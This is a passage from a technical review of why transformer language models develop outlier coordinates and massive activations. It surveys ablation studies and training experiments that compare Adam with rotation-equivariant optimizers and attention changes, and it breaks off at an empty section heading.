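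Subramanian and colleagues also removed the two largest weights from each of five newer models, including Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Gemma 2 9B, and found no effect. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal. But they chose these weights by size, whereas Yu and colleagues found theirs by tracing activation spikes. Tracing might well give a different result in Llama 3.2 1B, where a single column of one writing matrix produces most of the spike. The five null results are more useful as a control, because they show that removing a model's largest weights can be harmless. The collapse in the other five models was therefore not due to the size of the weights alone.

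In OLMo-1B, the same nine weight positions produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 texts that Subramanian and colleagues tried, as one would expect if the spikes act as a constant. It is less clear how losing this constant ruins the model. Removing the super weight from the original Llama 7B shrank the spike without eliminating it, and the weaker spiking token in Llama 2 7B still acts as a sink, so a smaller spike should not ruin the model by itself. Removing a single weight also changes the proportions between the spike coordinates, and therefore the direction of the normalized vector. This change in direction may do more harm than the smaller spike.

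In a broader experiment on attention weights, Dewage and colleagues found large effects that do not depend on the native basis. They split each attention matrix into its singular components, each of which pairs an input direction with an output direction and has a strength. Removing the unusually strong components from Mistral 7B reduced its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, from 81.4% to 25.6%, which is about chance. Removing an equal number of weak components from Llama 2 7B reduced accuracy only from 76.0% to 71.0%. Rotating the residual stream changes the directions of these components but not their strengths, so the same experiment would do the same damage to a rotated copy of the model.

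### Five proposed functions

Researchers have proposed at least five functions for outliers. They concern different kinds of outlier, and they predict different results if we replace a coordinate with its average:

| Proposed function | Outliers concerned | Expected effect of using the average |
|---|---|---|
| A constant bias | massive activations | almost none |
| A record of how common the current token is | outlier dimensions in BERT and RoBERTa | damage, because the value could no longer vary with the token |
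| A record of position | outlier dimensions in BERT and RoBERTa; massive activations at the first token | damage if one average replaces the values at all positions, little if each position has its own |
| A default prediction of common words | outlier dimensions in the last layer of models that predict the next token | little, if the default is the same in every context |
| Information about a task's answer | outlier dimensions in fine-tuned models | lower accuracy on that task |

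More than one proposed function can be correct, even within one model. The Llama 2 results strongly support a constant bias, but only for massive activations, and they do not show what BERT's outlier dimensions do.

### Common tokens and positions in BERT

Puccetti and colleagues compared the size of BERT-base's outlier coordinates at each token with how often that token occurs in text similar to BERT's training data. Size and frequency were much more strongly correlated for the outliers than for random coordinates. For coordinate 381, the correlation peaked in layers 4 to 6, where disabling the coordinate also did the most damage. For coordinate 308, the correlation was strong in the early layers and weak in the late ones, but disabling the coordinate hurt the prediction of hidden words most in the late layers. If the outliers encode token frequency, that could explain why disabling coordinate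 381 does damage, but it fits the results for coordinate 308 poorly.

Disabling the outliers also changed BERT's attention. In the full model, many heads give most of their attention to a few tokens, usually punctuation and the special markers that begin and end a text. In an example from layer 10, disabling both outliers removed this pattern. The tokens that receive such attention also tend to have large values at the two coordinates. BERT's outlier dimensions may therefore help create attention sinks, as massive activations do in later models. But the special markers are also among the most frequent tokens, so it is hard to separate this role from the encoding of token frequency.

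To test whether frequency causes the outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained three copies of BERT-medium from the same starting weights on different versions of the text. In one version, a separator token followed every sentence. In another, it followed only every 256 tokens, which made separators about ten times rarer. The last version had a separator after each sentence, but the team replaced half of the occurrences of common tokens with random rare ones. They then measured accuracy on MNLI:

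| Training text | Full model | Most harmful outlier disabled | Other outlier disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% | 78.8% |
| Separator after every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% | – |
| Separator after every sentence, common tokens made rarer | 76.8% | 74.4% | 75.8% |

The model trained with fewer common tokens lost only 2.4 points when its most important outlier was disabled, compared with 12.7 for the first model. This supports the frequency account, but replacing tokens at random also destroys much of the text's structure, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller loss could partly reflect a worse model. The frequency account does not easily explain why making the very common separator token rarer raised the loss to 31.8 points. They suggest that a model with only one outlier depends on it more. Each version was trained only once, so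 chance differences between runs could also have contributed.

They found no outliers in a protein sequence model or an audio model, and attribute this to vocabularies of 30 to 40 tokens, compared with tens of thousands in language models. The vision transformer's two outliers are harder to explain this way, because its tokens are image patches, which do not come from a fixed vocabulary with common and rare items.

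Luo and colleagues had proposed a different origin, the position embeddings that BERT adds at the input to mark each token's place in the text. Kovaleva and colleagues tested the input by setting the outlier coordinates to zero in the token, position and segment embeddings and in the LayerNorm that follows. The later layers still had abnormal values in those coordinates, so the input alone does not produce BERT's outliers. Position could still influence them through the later layers, and Puccetti and colleagues suggest that both mechanisms may contribute, since the two outliers matter at different depths.

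### Default predictions in the last layer

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied only the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, just before the model computes its scores for the next token. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its value was among the most extreme 1% in at least half of 50,000 contexts. Most of these coordinates are not outliers in earlier layers, and none has massive activations.

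The team set the outliers to zero and measured how often each model's top prediction was correct. They also counted how many different tokens the model predicted across all the contexts:

| Model | Outliers | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, outliers disabled | Different tokens, full model | Different tokens, outliers disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
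| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Disabling the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. Normalization cannot explain the damage in this case either, because Macocco and colleagues treat the model's scores as the product of these last-layer values and the unembedding matrix, with no rescaling in between.

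In the first five models, the outliers push predictions toward common words. When the team set every coordinate except the outliers to zero, Pythia predicted "the" in 15,272 of the 50,000 contexts. OLMo 2 still predicted the correct token in 7.4% of contexts, close to the 7.5% where the correct token is "the" or "a".

A nearly constant coordinate can have this effect through the unembedding matrix U. The score of token t is the sum of Uₜₖhₖ over all coordinates k, where h is the last-layer vector. If coordinate k is always about c, it adds about Uₜₖc to the score of token t in every context. In Pythia, the 36 outliers together add about 5 to the score of "the". This multiplies the odds of "the" by e⁵, or about 150, relative to a token whose score they don't change.

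Macocco and colleagues tested whether the bonus shrinks when a rarer word fits better, using contexts where Pythia predicts "States". The outliers still favored "the" by about as much as usual, but the other 5,084 coordinates added even more to the score of "States". The outliers therefore act as another constant bias, which the other coordinates must outweigh for the model to predict a rarer word. This one acts directly on the output scores instead of through attention.

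After 500 training steps, Pythia had only one outlier in its last layer, but it already predicted common words too often and used just 667 different tokens. Many outliers appeared at around 3,000 to 4,000 steps. Disabling the outliers lowered accuracy by 0.4 points at step 4,000, 3.3 at step 16,000 and 8.7 at the end of training. The model evidently learned to favor common words before it came to rely on a few coordinates to do so.

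The other three models do not fit this account. Disabling the outliers in OPT and Gemma has little effect, and the outliers' contributions to the scores of the tokens they favor nearly cancel out. StableLM loses 19 points of accuracy without its outliers, but it then predicts fewer distinct tokens instead of more.

BERT also showed the opposite of the main pattern, predicting common tokens more often and rare ones less often without its outliers. Macocco and colleagues mention differences in the kind of model and the definition of an outlier as possible reasons. Which layers are changed probably matters too. Puccetti and colleagues disabled coordinates in every layer, which disrupts how BERT combines information from the context, and a model that uses context poorly may predict common tokens more often. Changing only the last layer leaves that processing intact and removes the preference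 for common tokens itself.

### Do outliers carry information about a task?

The two outliers of BERT-base matter for different tasks. Besides MNLI, Puccetti and colleagues tested CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and STS-B, where it rates how similar two sentences are. The scores for these two tasks are correlations multiplied by 100:

| Disabled after fine-tuning | MNLI | CoLA | STS-B |
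|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.5 | 56.9 | 89.0 |
| Two random coordinates | 84.5 | 56.4 | 88.9 |
| Coordinate 308 | 81.4 | 47.3 | 56.9 |
| Coordinate 381 | 73.2 | 33.8 | 78.1 |
| Both outliers | 58.4 | 15.9 | 35.7 |

Coordinate 308 matters more for similarity and coordinate 381 more for grammar, as Kovaleva and colleagues had also found. The size of the effect varies between fine-tuning runs, and with coordinate 308 disabled, the standard deviation of the STS-B score across runs was 17 points.

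These differences could mean that each coordinate carries information about particular tasks. But removing a constant could also harm some tasks more than others if their classifiers depend on it to different degrees. To lower the correlation on a similarity task, removing the constant would have to do more than shift every rating by the same amount, because a uniform shift leaves a correlation unchanged. Trying to predict the answers from the coordinate's value alone would test more directly whether it carries task information. Puccetti and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which the same parameters were especially relevant for recovering several linguistic properties from BERT's vectors.

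However, fine-tuning does not require these coordinates. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both outliers before fine-tuning instead of afterwards, BERT lost only 0.7 to 2.9 points on each task. It could evidently learn to represent the answers using other coordinates. This is a weak test, though, because even a BERT with random starting weights learns these tasks fairly well.

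## Training experiments that change the optimizer

Disabling a coordinate shows how much a finished model relies on it, but not why training put a large value there. The forward pass works equally well in any rotated basis, so the cause probably lies in the training procedure. The main candidate is Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, because it adjusts each weight separately. Several teams have tested this by training the same model with different optimizers. Replacing Adam usually shrinks the outliers, but in some models they persisted until the team also changed the architecture.

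### Why Adam's steps depend on the axes

An optimizer changes a model's weights w step by step, using the *gradient* g, which lists how quickly the loss rises as each weight increases. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves directly against the gradient:

w → w − ηg

Here η is the learning rate. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, m for the gradient and v for its square:

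m → β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v → β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w → w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The squaring, the square root and the division all act on each weight separately. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and ε is a small constant, often 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a model has two weights and the first gradient is (3, 1). After bias correction, m̂ and √v̂ are both (3, 1), so their ratio is (1, 1). Apart from the minus sign, the step points in that direction, about 27 degrees away from the gradient. If the axes are turned so that the first one lies along the gradient, the gradient becomes (3.16, 0), the ratio becomes (1, 0), and the step points along the gradient. The loss and the starting point are the same in both cases, so only the choice of axes changes the step's direction.

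### Why SGD and Muon treat all axes alike

An optimizer is *rotation equivariant* if training in rotated coordinates gives the rotated version of the same model. To check this for SGD, take a model with a reading matrix A and a writing matrix B, and its rotated twin with ARᵀ and RB. Let G be the gradient for A. A small change D in A changes the loss by tr(GᵀD), the sum of the products of matching entries. In the twin, the same change is DRᵀ, and

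tr((GRᵀ)ᵀ(DRᵀ)) = tr(RGᵀDRᵀ) = tr(GᵀD),

so the twin's gradient is GRᵀ. The same reasoning shows that the gradient for a writing matrix changes from G to RG. Gradients therefore rotate just as the weights do. After one step of SGD, the twin's reading matrix is

ARᵀ − ηGRᵀ = (A − ηG)Rᵀ,

which is the original model's new reading matrix, rotated. Writing matrices behave in the same way, so the two models remain twins after every step. Momentum, which adds past gradients to the current one, doesn't change this, because a sum of rotated gradients is the rotated sum.

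Muon is a newer optimizer for weight matrices. As Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, describe it, Muon collects gradients in a momentum matrix M and splits this matrix into singular components, M = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the strength of each component. Muon sets all the strengths to 1 and uses O = UVᵀ as its step. In the twin, the momentum of a reading matrix is

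MRᵀ = UΣ(RV)ᵀ.

The columns of RV are also perpendicular unit vectors, so Muon's step is U(RV)ᵀ = ORᵀ, the rotated version of the original step. For a writing matrix, RM = (RU)ΣVᵀ, and the step is RO. Muon is therefore rotation equivariant too. Adam is not rotation equivariant, because squaring the entries of GRᵀ does not give the same result as squaring the entries of G and then rotating.

If the starting weights are independent Gaussian numbers, every rotated version of a starting point is as likely as the original. If the optimizer is also equivariant, every rotated version of the trained model is equally likely, so a token's expected kurtosis is just under 3, whatever the model has learned.

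The prediction requires every part of the model to treat the axes alike. Separate normalization gains for each coordinate violate this condition. So does Muon as normally used, because embeddings, output projections and scalar parameters stay on AdamW, the usual form of Adam, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). One variant, *NorMuon*, also rescales each row of the update separately. The rows of a matrix that writes to the stream correspond to the stream's coordinates, so by the argument above this would restore some dependence on the axes.

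### Ruling out normalization and rounding

Elhage and colleagues attributed outlier dimensions to Adam after ruling out other causes. They trained a model with 200 million parameters, ran 128 texts of 1,024 tokens each through it, and counted the coordinates that exceeded 6 in magnitude at least once. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280.

The first experiment tested LayerNorm's role by removing its mean subtraction and using a single learned gain for all coordinates. The resulting model performed as well as the original, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

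The next candidate explanation was rounding. Computers store activations with a limited number of digits, and in one common 16-bit format, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated that a model might put large and small features in different coordinates to avoid such rounding errors. Rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, so rounding in the forward pass was an unlikely cause, but rounding could still have affected the gradients during training.

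To test that, Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the blocks and the stream. In the "shared rotation" model, every block read from and wrote to the stream through the same rotation R. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write had its own rotation. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the original, so a transformer does not need a common set of axes to train well.

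The kurtosis of the residual stream was almost exactly 3 in both models. In the shared-rotation model, however, the vectors that the blocks receive after the rotation had outliers, with tails about as heavy as in the original model.

Let x be the stream, R the shared rotation, and y = Rᵀx the rotated vector that the blocks read. A block adds RBσ(Ay) to x, so it adds Bσ(Ay) to y. If the embeddings also pass through R, then y develops exactly like the stream of an ordinary model, apart from rounding. The rotation therefore changes only the axes along which the software adds up and rounds the stream. If that rounding caused the outliers, they would have appeared in x, but they appeared in y. This is strong evidence against rounding in the stream as the cause, but it does not single out Adam, because any cause that acts along the axes of the stored weights would produce the same pattern.

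The independent rotations are more informative about the cause, because the stored axes of different blocks then point in different directions of the stream. With these rotations, the vectors entering the blocks had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in the early layers. Elhage and colleagues concluded that a single layer has a small effect, and that layers together produce large outliers when they share their axes.

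Adam was the strongest remaining operation that depends on the axes. The team called this conclusion provisional because they had not trained a model without Adam and could not rule out a mechanism they had overlooked.

### Replacing Adam with SGD

In 2024, two researchers trained a 12-million-parameter model twice on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD plus momentum. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 throughout training with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which was practical only because the model was so small.

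This result fits the prediction from equivariance, and the paper presents it as conclusive proof that Adam causes the outliers. But other differences between the two training runs could have contributed. Besides treating the axes differently, SGD also takes much smaller steps than Adam for weights with small gradients, and the two models had very different numbers of updates.

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared more optimizers on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. All the runs in this table used a single normalization gain for all coordinates and *softmax-1*, a change to attention that lets a head's attention weights sum to less than 1, so the head doesn't need a sink. The values are plain kurtosis, not excess kurtosis.

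| Optimizer | Training steps | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 40,000 | 26.6 | 140.0 |
| RMSProp | 40,000 | 27.4 | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum | 320,000 | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum | 320,000 | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | 40,000 | 26.8 | 3.0 |

RMSProp divides by √v as Adam does but uses the current gradient instead of the average m. It still produced large outliers, so scaling each weight's update separately is enough to create them without momentum. SGD with momentum reached a lower perplexity than Adam, so a model can predict text well without large outliers. The SGD model's kurtosis of 5.0 is small but well above what a random rotation would give. With 768 coordinates, kurtosis varies between random rotations with a standard deviation of only about 0.18, so some minor influence still favored the native axes in that run.

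### Running Adam in different axes

The last optimizer in the table, OrthoAdam, isolates the choice of axes better than SGD can. Kaul and colleagues designed it for this purpose. It multiplies the gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix Q, computes Adam's step from the result, and multiplies the step by Qᵀ before applying it to the weights. Like Adam, it scales each number separately, but each number now corresponds to a mixture of weights instead of a single weight. OrthoAdam is not strictly equivariant, because it favors the axes that Q defines, but those axes have no connection to the model's own coordinates, and each weight matrix has a different Q.

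In the table, OrthoAdam reduced the kurtosis from 140 to 3 with almost no change in perplexity and the same number of steps. Neither slower training nor a lack of adaptive scaling can explain that difference. But the result depended on the rest of the model:

| Normalization | Attention | Kurtosis with Adam | Kurtosis with OrthoAdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gain for all coordinates | softmax-1 | 140.0 | 3.0 |
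| RMSNorm with a gain per coordinate | softmax-1 | 230.4 | 380.9 |
| LayerNorm | softmax-1 | 244.7 | 188.4 |
| One gain for all coordinates | ordinary softmax | – | 323.0 |

OrthoAdam did not remove the outliers when each coordinate had its own gain, and with RMSNorm it produced higher kurtosis than Adam. This would be expected if the gains, like Adam, favor the native axes. The kurtosis of 323 in the last row is harder to explain, because neither the normalization nor the optimizer in that model should have favored the native axes. Ordinary attention was still enough to bring the outliers back.

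Longer training runs show which tokens were responsible. Kaul and colleagues measured the first token separately from all the others:

| Model | Token | Adam | Adam and softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | OrthoAdam and softmax-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 60M | first | 313.8 | 105.6 | 260.8 | 7.6 |
| GPT-2, 60M | others | 77.9 | 81.4 | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| GPT-2, 130M | first | 514.9 | 175.4 | 446.4 | 10.1 |
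| GPT-2, 130M | others | 141.5 | 144.2 | 20.2 | 7.3 |
| Llama 2 design, 130M | first | 435.0 | 208.2 | 435.8 | 4.2 |
| Llama 2 design, 130M | others | 170.0 | 181.2 | 169.5 | 6.9 |

In the GPT-2 models, OrthoAdam alone removed most of the outliers at ordinary tokens but few of those at the first token. In the Llama 2 design, it changed nothing unless the model also used softmax-1. Only OrthoAdam and softmax-1 together worked in every model, including one with 1.4 billion parameters, where they reduced the kurtosis at the first token from 1,657 to 3.1.

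OrthoAdam may not completely remove Adam's dependence on the native axes. The published algorithm treats the weights as one long vector, which would require an orthogonal matrix Q with about 5.6 trillion entries for a single 768 by 3,072 weight matrix. A practical version has to use a smaller Q. If this Q mixes only the neurons of a reading matrix, for example, Adam still scales each coordinate of the stream separately. The strong first-token outliers might come from such a remaining dependence, but Kaul and colleagues did not test this.

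The SOAP optimizer also runs Adam in different axes. During training, it estimates the main axes of the gradients, rotates the gradient to those axes, runs AdamW there, and rotates the step back. Since these axes rotate with the weights, SOAP should be approximately rotation equivariant.

In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) compared SOAP with AdamW in OPT-style models with 125 million parameters. They calculated kurtosis by taking the root mean square of each coordinate over many tokens and then comparing the coordinates, so their values are not comparable with those of Kaul and colleagues.

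| Attention blocks | AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁸ | AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁵ | SOAP, ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 |
| Gated | 28.8 | 16.0 | 16.7 |

With standard blocks, SOAP removed most of the outliers and also lowered perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. With gated attention, which lets a head switch off its output, SOAP had a smaller effect, and a larger ε worked just as well. He and colleagues also ran AdaFactor, a relative of Adam, with and without such a rotation, and the rotated version again had smaller outliers.

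### Adaptivity and learning rate

Varying ε gives a further test, because a large ε makes Adam behave more like SGD. If the first gradient for two weights is (10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁷) and ε = 10⁻⁸, Adam's steps are 0.99η and 0.91η, almost equal despite the tenfold difference between the gradients. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the steps are 0.091η and 0.0099η, nearly in proportion to the gradients, so the direction of the step depends much less on the choice of axes.

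He et al. found that a larger ε reduced outliers in their 130-million-parameter models, as equivariance would suggest, without slowing training. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the same change kept the kurtosis below 10 but slowed training considerably.

A lower learning rate also reduced outliers. In one comparison, He and colleagues lowered the maximum rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 without slowing training. In the OPT models with standard blocks, raising the rate from 0.0004 to 0.001 increased the kurtosis from 46.7 to 61.4, while the gated models stayed at 28.8. The learning rate is not directly connected to the axes. Its effect suggests that large steps build up the dependence on the axes, but also that outlier size has causes besides the optimizer's geometry.

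Because SGD trains transformers slowly, He et al. also compared SGD and Adam on a simpler network, an image classifier that both train at similar speeds. SGD again produced fewer outliers, so slow training cannot be the only reason for the difference.

### Muon at 1.4 billion parameters

SGD is too slow for large language models, but Muon is not. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained models of the Llama design with 1.4 billion parameters and made three changes:

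- They used Muon for the weight matrices but kept Adam for the embeddings, which made training faster.
- They replaced the normalization gains with a single gain for all coordinates.
- They placed a learned square matrix between the embeddings and the stream, and another before the unembedding matrix. These start as orthogonal matrices, so any axes that Adam favors in the embeddings no longer coincide with the coordinates of the stream. After training, the matrices can be merged into the embeddings.

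They tested several combinations on 100 billion tokens. The table gives excess kurtosis:

| Optimizer | Single gain | Embedding projection | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | no | no | 1,818.56 | 11.4 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | no | no | 1,575.12 | 11.4 |
| Muon for embeddings too | no | no | 361.35 | 11.7 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | no | yes | 703.23 | 12.3 |
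| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | yes | no | 66.69 | 11.2 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | yes | yes | 0.04 | 11.2 |

Muon in its usual form lowered the kurtosis by only 13%. Extending Muon to the embeddings lowered the kurtosis by 80%, which means that much of the remaining kurtosis came from the small part of the model that Adam still trained. The single gain had an even larger effect. Only the model with all three changes had a kurtosis close to 0, the Gaussian value.

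The changes also reinforce each other. In the Muon model, the single gain alone divided the excess kurtosis by about 24, and the embedding projection alone divided it by about 2. If these effects multiplied, together they would leave an excess kurtosis of about 30, but they left 0.04. Equivariance explains this well. Outliers can form along the native axes if any part of the training treats those axes differently, and the other layers then carry the outliers forward. The coordinates become indistinguishable only when every part treats all axes alike.

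The table lacks two runs that would separate the causes more cleanly. The first would use Adam with the single gain and the embedding projection, to test whether Muon is needed. Elhage and colleagues and Kaul and colleagues found that Adam models kept large outliers even with a single gain, which suggests that it is. The second would use Muon for all matrices with a single gain, and by the argument above it should need no embedding projection.

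Park and colleagues then trained the full combination on one trillion tokens, and its kurtosis stayed low to the end. The figure of 0.04 comes from the shorter run. Muon ran at 97.9% of Adam's speed and needed a third less memory. With its weights and activations reduced to 4 bits, the new model averaged 35.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5% for a model trained with Adam on the same amount of text. The new model had no massive activations, but it still had attention sinks. Its heads gave the sink token a high score instead of giving the other tokens strongly negative ones.

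These training experiments all measure the size of coordinates. None tests whether the ordinary coordinates still match those of other models better than random axes do, as de Varda and colleagues found for public models. If Adam also causes this small advantage, it should disappear in a model like the one Park and colleagues trained.

### Why do only a few coordinates grow?

Adam's dependence on the axes explains how the native coordinates can differ from other directions, but not why a few of them become so large. The simplest analysis even predicts that Adam's geometry would tend to make weights equal in size. Qu and colleagues studied an optimizer that, like Adam in its first step, uses only the sign of each gradient entry. They proved that when this optimizer fits a linear model to a single example, it finds the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible. For the input (3,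 1) and the target 1, this solution is (0.25, 0.25), while Muon reaches (0.3, 0.1). Something in longer training must therefore overcome Adam's tendency to equalize weights.

Kaul and colleagues propose that Adam makes especially large updates to the weights of a few coordinates. In their models, the largest weights belong to the outlier coordinates, particularly in the matrices that write to the residual stream. This shows where the growth happened but not that Adam caused it, because a coordinate with large values needs large weights whatever the cause.

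Such unequal growth may come from the way Adam treats noisy gradients. Suppose two weights both have an average gradient of 1, but the gradient's standard deviation is 10 for the first and 1 for the second. SGD moves both equally far on average. Adam divides by √v̂, which is about 10 for the first weight and 1.4 for the second, so it moves the second about seven times as far. A coordinate that serves as a constant might have unusually steady gradients and so outgrow the others. None of the training experiments above tests this idea.

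Elhage and colleagues suggest that layers collude to make a small difference between coordinates larger. If one block writes slightly larger values to a coordinate, later blocks can come to rely on it, and the gradients then reinforce the difference. The outliers stayed small when independent rotations left the layers with no axes in common, which supports part of this idea, but the feedback itself has not been tested.

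He and colleagues offer a more mathematical account, based on how similar the tokens' vectors are to one another. Let X be a matrix with one row for each of n tokens and one column for each of d coordinates, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. The matrices XXᵀ and XᵀX have the same sum of squared entries. The first contains the products between tokens, and the diagonal of the second contains the size of each coordinate. If K is their version of kurtosis, this gives

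n²dK + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (XᵀX)ᵢⱼ² = Σₐ,ᵦ (XXᵀ)ₐᵦ².

The second term on the left can't be negative, so K can't exceed the right side. When all tokens have vectors of the same length, this limit is d times the average squared cosine similarity between tokens. With d = 768 coordinates, the limit is about 8 for a typical similarity of 0.1 and about 620 for a similarity of 0.9.

In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer with the largest outliers had a kurtosis above 1,000 and an average similarity between tokens above 0.8. Both values peaked at about the same time in training. Similar tokens make outliers possible but don't guarantee them. A rotation leaves the right side of the equation unchanged and moves the excess from the kurtosis to the other term on the left. If every token had the same random vector, K would be only about 3. A full explanation must therefore include something that favors the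 native axes. He and colleagues found that the link between similarity and kurtosis depends on whether the optimizer scales each weight separately.

They also split the change in kurtosis after each update into terms proportional to the learning rate η, η² and higher powers. The rise came mainly from the higher-power terms, which shrink faster than the η term when the learning rate falls. This would explain why a lower learning rate reduces outliers, though it does not identify which coordinates will grow.

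*S2D* (Chavan, Lele and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation, attributing outliers to the growth of a weight matrix's largest singular values during long training with AdamW. It compares three image models, CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2, each trained more extensively than the one before. In the fifth layer's feed-forward block, the component with the largest singular value supplied 5% of the largest activation in CLIP, 3% in SigLIP and 93% in SigLIP 2. The pattern did not appear in the first layer, where that component supplied no more than 8% in any of the models. The models also differ in their data and training objectives.

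A large singular value can explain why a vector is long, but not why its length is concentrated in one coordinate, because rotation leaves singular values unchanged. The causation could also run the other way, since a single row of large weights gives a matrix a large singular value. Chavan and colleagues also measured the neurons of feed-forward blocks, where the nonlinear function already gives the axes a special role.

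### What to expect from larger Muon models

Developers already use Muon well beyond experimental models. Qu and colleagues list Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, and GLM-4.5 among the models trained with it, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) surveyed 28 leading language models and found that every developer who disclosed an optimizer had used a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon. It also found that the Muon variants still train bias terms with AdamW.

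The ablation by Park and colleagues gives reason to doubt that this switch removes outliers. A large model that keeps AdamW for its embeddings and a separate normalization gain for each coordinate resembles their second run, which had an excess kurtosis of 1,575. But their models had only 1.4 billion parameters, and they had not yet tried larger ones, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a model like Kimi K2.

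Qu and colleagues trained two models with 561 million parameters and found that Muon spread the strength of the attention matrices over more singular components than Adam did. This result can't show whether Muon also produced fewer outlier coordinates, because singular values stay the same when the basis is rotated.

Switching to Muon after training with AdamW appears to do little to reduce outliers. Chavan and colleagues tried this with SigLIP 2, and the largest activations in the ninth layer's feed-forward block remained large. An equivariant optimizer tends neither to create alignment with the axes nor to remove it. We should expect a kurtosis near 3 only if the starting weights favor no axis, and the weights of an AdamW-trained model already favor some axes.

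## Training experiments that change the architecture

Other training experiments change the network and mostly leave the optimizer alone. In many of them, the largest values shrink by a factor of ten or more, with little or no loss in prediction quality.

### Attention heads with nothing to add

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, traced outliers to attention heads that have nothing useful to add to a token's vector. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it cannot attend to nothing, but it can add almost nothing by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero. In a BERT-base model fine-tuned on MNLI, over 97% of the outliers fell on separator tokens, periods and commas. The head that the team examined gave most of its attention to these tokens, whose value vectors were small.

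They chose this head because outlier coordinate 180 falls in the third block of 64 coordinates, which they matched to the third head. But the reading matrices mix all coordinates of the stream, so no coordinate belongs to a particular head. They saw similar patterns in several other heads, so the finding does not depend on this choice.

Their explanation for the large values starts with softmax, the function that turns scores into attention weights. Softmax never outputs exactly zero, so a head needs a large gap between scores to make the weights on other tokens negligible. In a text of 100 tokens, the favored token's score must be 9.2 higher than the others to leave them 1% of the attention in total, and 11.5 higher to leave them 0.1%. LayerNorm limits the size of the attention block's input, so the preceding feed-forward block must write a very large value to produce that gap after normalization.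 Because the weights never reach zero, the gradient keeps widening the gap throughout training.

Bondarenko and colleagues tried two remedies. *Clipped softmax* stretches the attention weights slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1, then clips them to that range. In one of their settings, any weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero and passes back no gradient. *Gated attention* multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the token's current vector.

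| Model | Attention | Perplexity | Largest value | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | standard | 4.49 | 735 | 3,076 |
| BERT-base | clipped softmax | 4.39 | 21.5 | 80 |
| BERT-base | gated | 4.45 | 39.2 | 201 |
| OPT-125M | standard | 15.84 | 340 | 1,778 |
| OPT-125M | clipped softmax | 16.29 | 63.2 | 19,728 |
| OPT-125M | gated | 15.55 | 8.7 | 18.9 |
| OPT-1.3B | standard | 12.13 | 428 | 2,756 |
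| OPT-1.3B | gated | 12.21 | 67.2 | 444 |

With clipped softmax, OPT-125M's largest value fell by 80% while its kurtosis rose elevenfold, which the team could not explain. Kurtosis across one token's 768 coordinates cannot exceed 768, so the team must have pooled values from many tokens. Pooled kurtosis also rises when some tokens have longer vectors than others. If one token in 512 has a vector 100 times as long as the rest, the pooled kurtosis is about 1,390 even after a random rotation. The reported kurtosis is therefore weak evidence for or against alignment with the axes.

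Softmax-1, which Kaul and colleagues used in their optimizer experiments, is a simpler remedy. It adds 1 to the denominator of softmax, which has the same effect as an extra token whose score and value vector are always zero. In a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters, it cut the first token's share of attention from 46% to 4%. When the team trained a model with ordinary softmax but let the first ten tokens all attend to one another, a sink still formed, but on the fifth token. Softmax thus seems to create the need for a sink, while the rule that tokens attend only backwards makes the first token the obvious place for it.

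### The 7-billion-parameter runs

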